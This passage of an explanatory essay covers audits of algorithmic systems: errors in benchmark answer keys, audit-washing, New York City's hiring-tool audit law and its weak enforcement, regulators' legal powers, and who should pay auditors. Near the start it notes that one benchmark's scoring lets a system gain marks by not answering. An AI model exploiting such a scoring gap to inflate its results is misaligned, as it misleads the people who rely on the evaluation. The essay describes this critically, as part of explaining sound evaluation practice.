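- A scheduling task allowed gaps of at most one hour between requests, but the program checked for 24 hours.
- A question-answering benchmark left unanswered questions out of the average. Counting them as zero lowered Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2%.

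The last error is the same as dropping undecidable cases from a sample, and it rewards a system for failing to produce an answer.

A third kind of fault, contradictory labels, has no obvious repair. In a benchmark for detecting policy violations, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of cases with identical inputs but opposite labels. One version's test set of 11,545 cases contained 60 of these groups. Any checker that gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 cases in that test set. The original cases may have differed in some detail that the summaries omitted, so nobody can tell from the inputs which labels are wrong.

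Errors in an answer key can spread to a model's answers if an auditor also uses the key to guide the model. Xiao and Cai asked three models how much property a couple could not protect from creditors. One of them, Haiku, got all 69 cases right with no intermediate answers in the prompt, 50 with the benchmark's own intermediate answers, and 68 with corrected ones.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose files they could inspect and read only selected cases closely, so their findings don't show how common such errors are overall. But a company that has a model write its test cases should expect some of them. Koren and colleagues reviewed low-scoring airline cases that models had generated and found some whose expected behaviour included forbidden actions or left out a required confirmation.

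In the lamp case, the marketplace's answer key might give "charge the seller" as the correct answer for every breakage of unknown cause. A system that correctly abstained would then lose marks, and its developer might train it to stop abstaining. The auditor can guard against errors in the key by having a second person work out a sample of the answers from the policy alone. When a capable system's answer differs from the key, the auditor should reread the policy before recording an error.

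### Audit-washing

An audit can also give a company credit it hasn't earned. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies advertise trivial environmental efforts. It argues that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it reassures people about a harmful practice.

Outside reviews can go wrong, as can self-assessments. In privacy settlements, the FTC often requires a company to hire an outside assessor, who checks the company's practices against the company's own goals rather than an independent standard. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that one such assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance, even though the company had lost several court rulings over its services in the same period.

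Independent auditors may also find serious problems without changing anything. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors published an 89-page report in July 2020 that sharply criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and voting misinformation. The public learned a good deal from the audit, but its weakness was that Facebook alone decided how to respond. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

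### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

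Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits required by New York City's AI hiring law, because the city kept no public list. By November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The 2% is not a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An outsider therefore can't tell a company that broke the law from one that decided it wasn't covered, a problem Lucas Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

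Many of the published audits reveal little. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Assuming the worst case for missing applicants, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

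Some audits used no data from real applicants. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. An audit could also combine data from several employers, so a company could publish results that included few or none of its own applicants. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants.

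Enforcement was also weak. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had also relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know how a tool ranked them, and 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

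The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new data division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the priorities. This should help the department find employers who publish nothing. It won't make the published audits more informative unless the city also changes what they must contain.

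The city has a similar problem with its own software. An auditor can't sample decisions from a system that an agency never listed, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### What legal powers can reach

Outsiders without legal powers can still raise good questions about a system. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* reported that Britain's interior ministry faced a possible investigation into its use of AI in asylum processing. The Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, had raised questions in its research about the technology's accuracy, transparency and safeguards. Settling the question of accuracy would require comparing the tools' output with the asylum files, which are confidential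 for good reason. An investigator with a right to see the files could do that, but a campaign group would normally have to rely on published documents and whatever staff or applicants chose to share.

A voluntary auditor sees only what the client agrees to provide, but a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, can compel the client and others to provide more. In the lamp case, a regulator could demand the software firm's support messages to find out whether other marketplaces had complained about the default charge. It could also get the payment company's own list of charges, or question a former engineer under oath. Destroying documents after receiving a subpoena can be a crime. But a company can challenge a subpoena in court, and investigators usually need some suspicion before they know what to ask for.

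Supervisors can examine a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, can routinely examine the records and models of banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In January 2025 it reported that its examiners had built alternatives to some lenders' credit-scoring models, which they couldn't have done from a published summary. The alternatives appeared to reduce differences between groups while predicting about as well. However, individual examinations are confidential, so borrowers seldom learn what the examiners found at their own bank. Examinations may also become less common, because the bureau told its staff in April 2025 that it planned to halve their number.

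Neither power can recover a record that nobody kept. No general system of examinations covers refund decisions, so in practice most marketplaces choose between a voluntary audit and no audit until something goes wrong.

### Whether companies should pay for their own audits

There is a good case for letting companies pay for their own audits. Businesses have long paid the accountants who audit their financial statements, and investors rely on the results. The German Marshall Fund sees audits as a flexible form of regulation that could do for algorithms what financial audits did for business. Regulators have too few specialists to inspect every refund system, and it seems fair that the company that profits from the software should pay to have it checked. A hired auditor can also see prompts, photos and settings the company would never publish, and can report a fault before any customer complains.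 If the lamp's marketplace had commissioned an audit of its payment settings, the auditor might have found the default charge in an afternoon.

An auditor who wants the client's business next year has a reason to report favourably. The client may also choose the scope, the period and the data, so even an honest auditor can produce a favourable report by answering a narrow question. For example, an auditor of the marketplace in the lamp example could truthfully certify that every notice names a rule without checking whether the sellers owed the money.

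An experiment with pollution audits suggests that the way auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

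Emissions are easier to remeasure than the quality of a refund decision, so the effect might be smaller for software. But the same arrangement would work with industry funding. Companies could pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors and have a second team recheck some of their cases. The Comptroller's review in New York was a recheck of this kind. Without it, people might have taken the city's count of one problem in 32 companies as a sign that most were complying.
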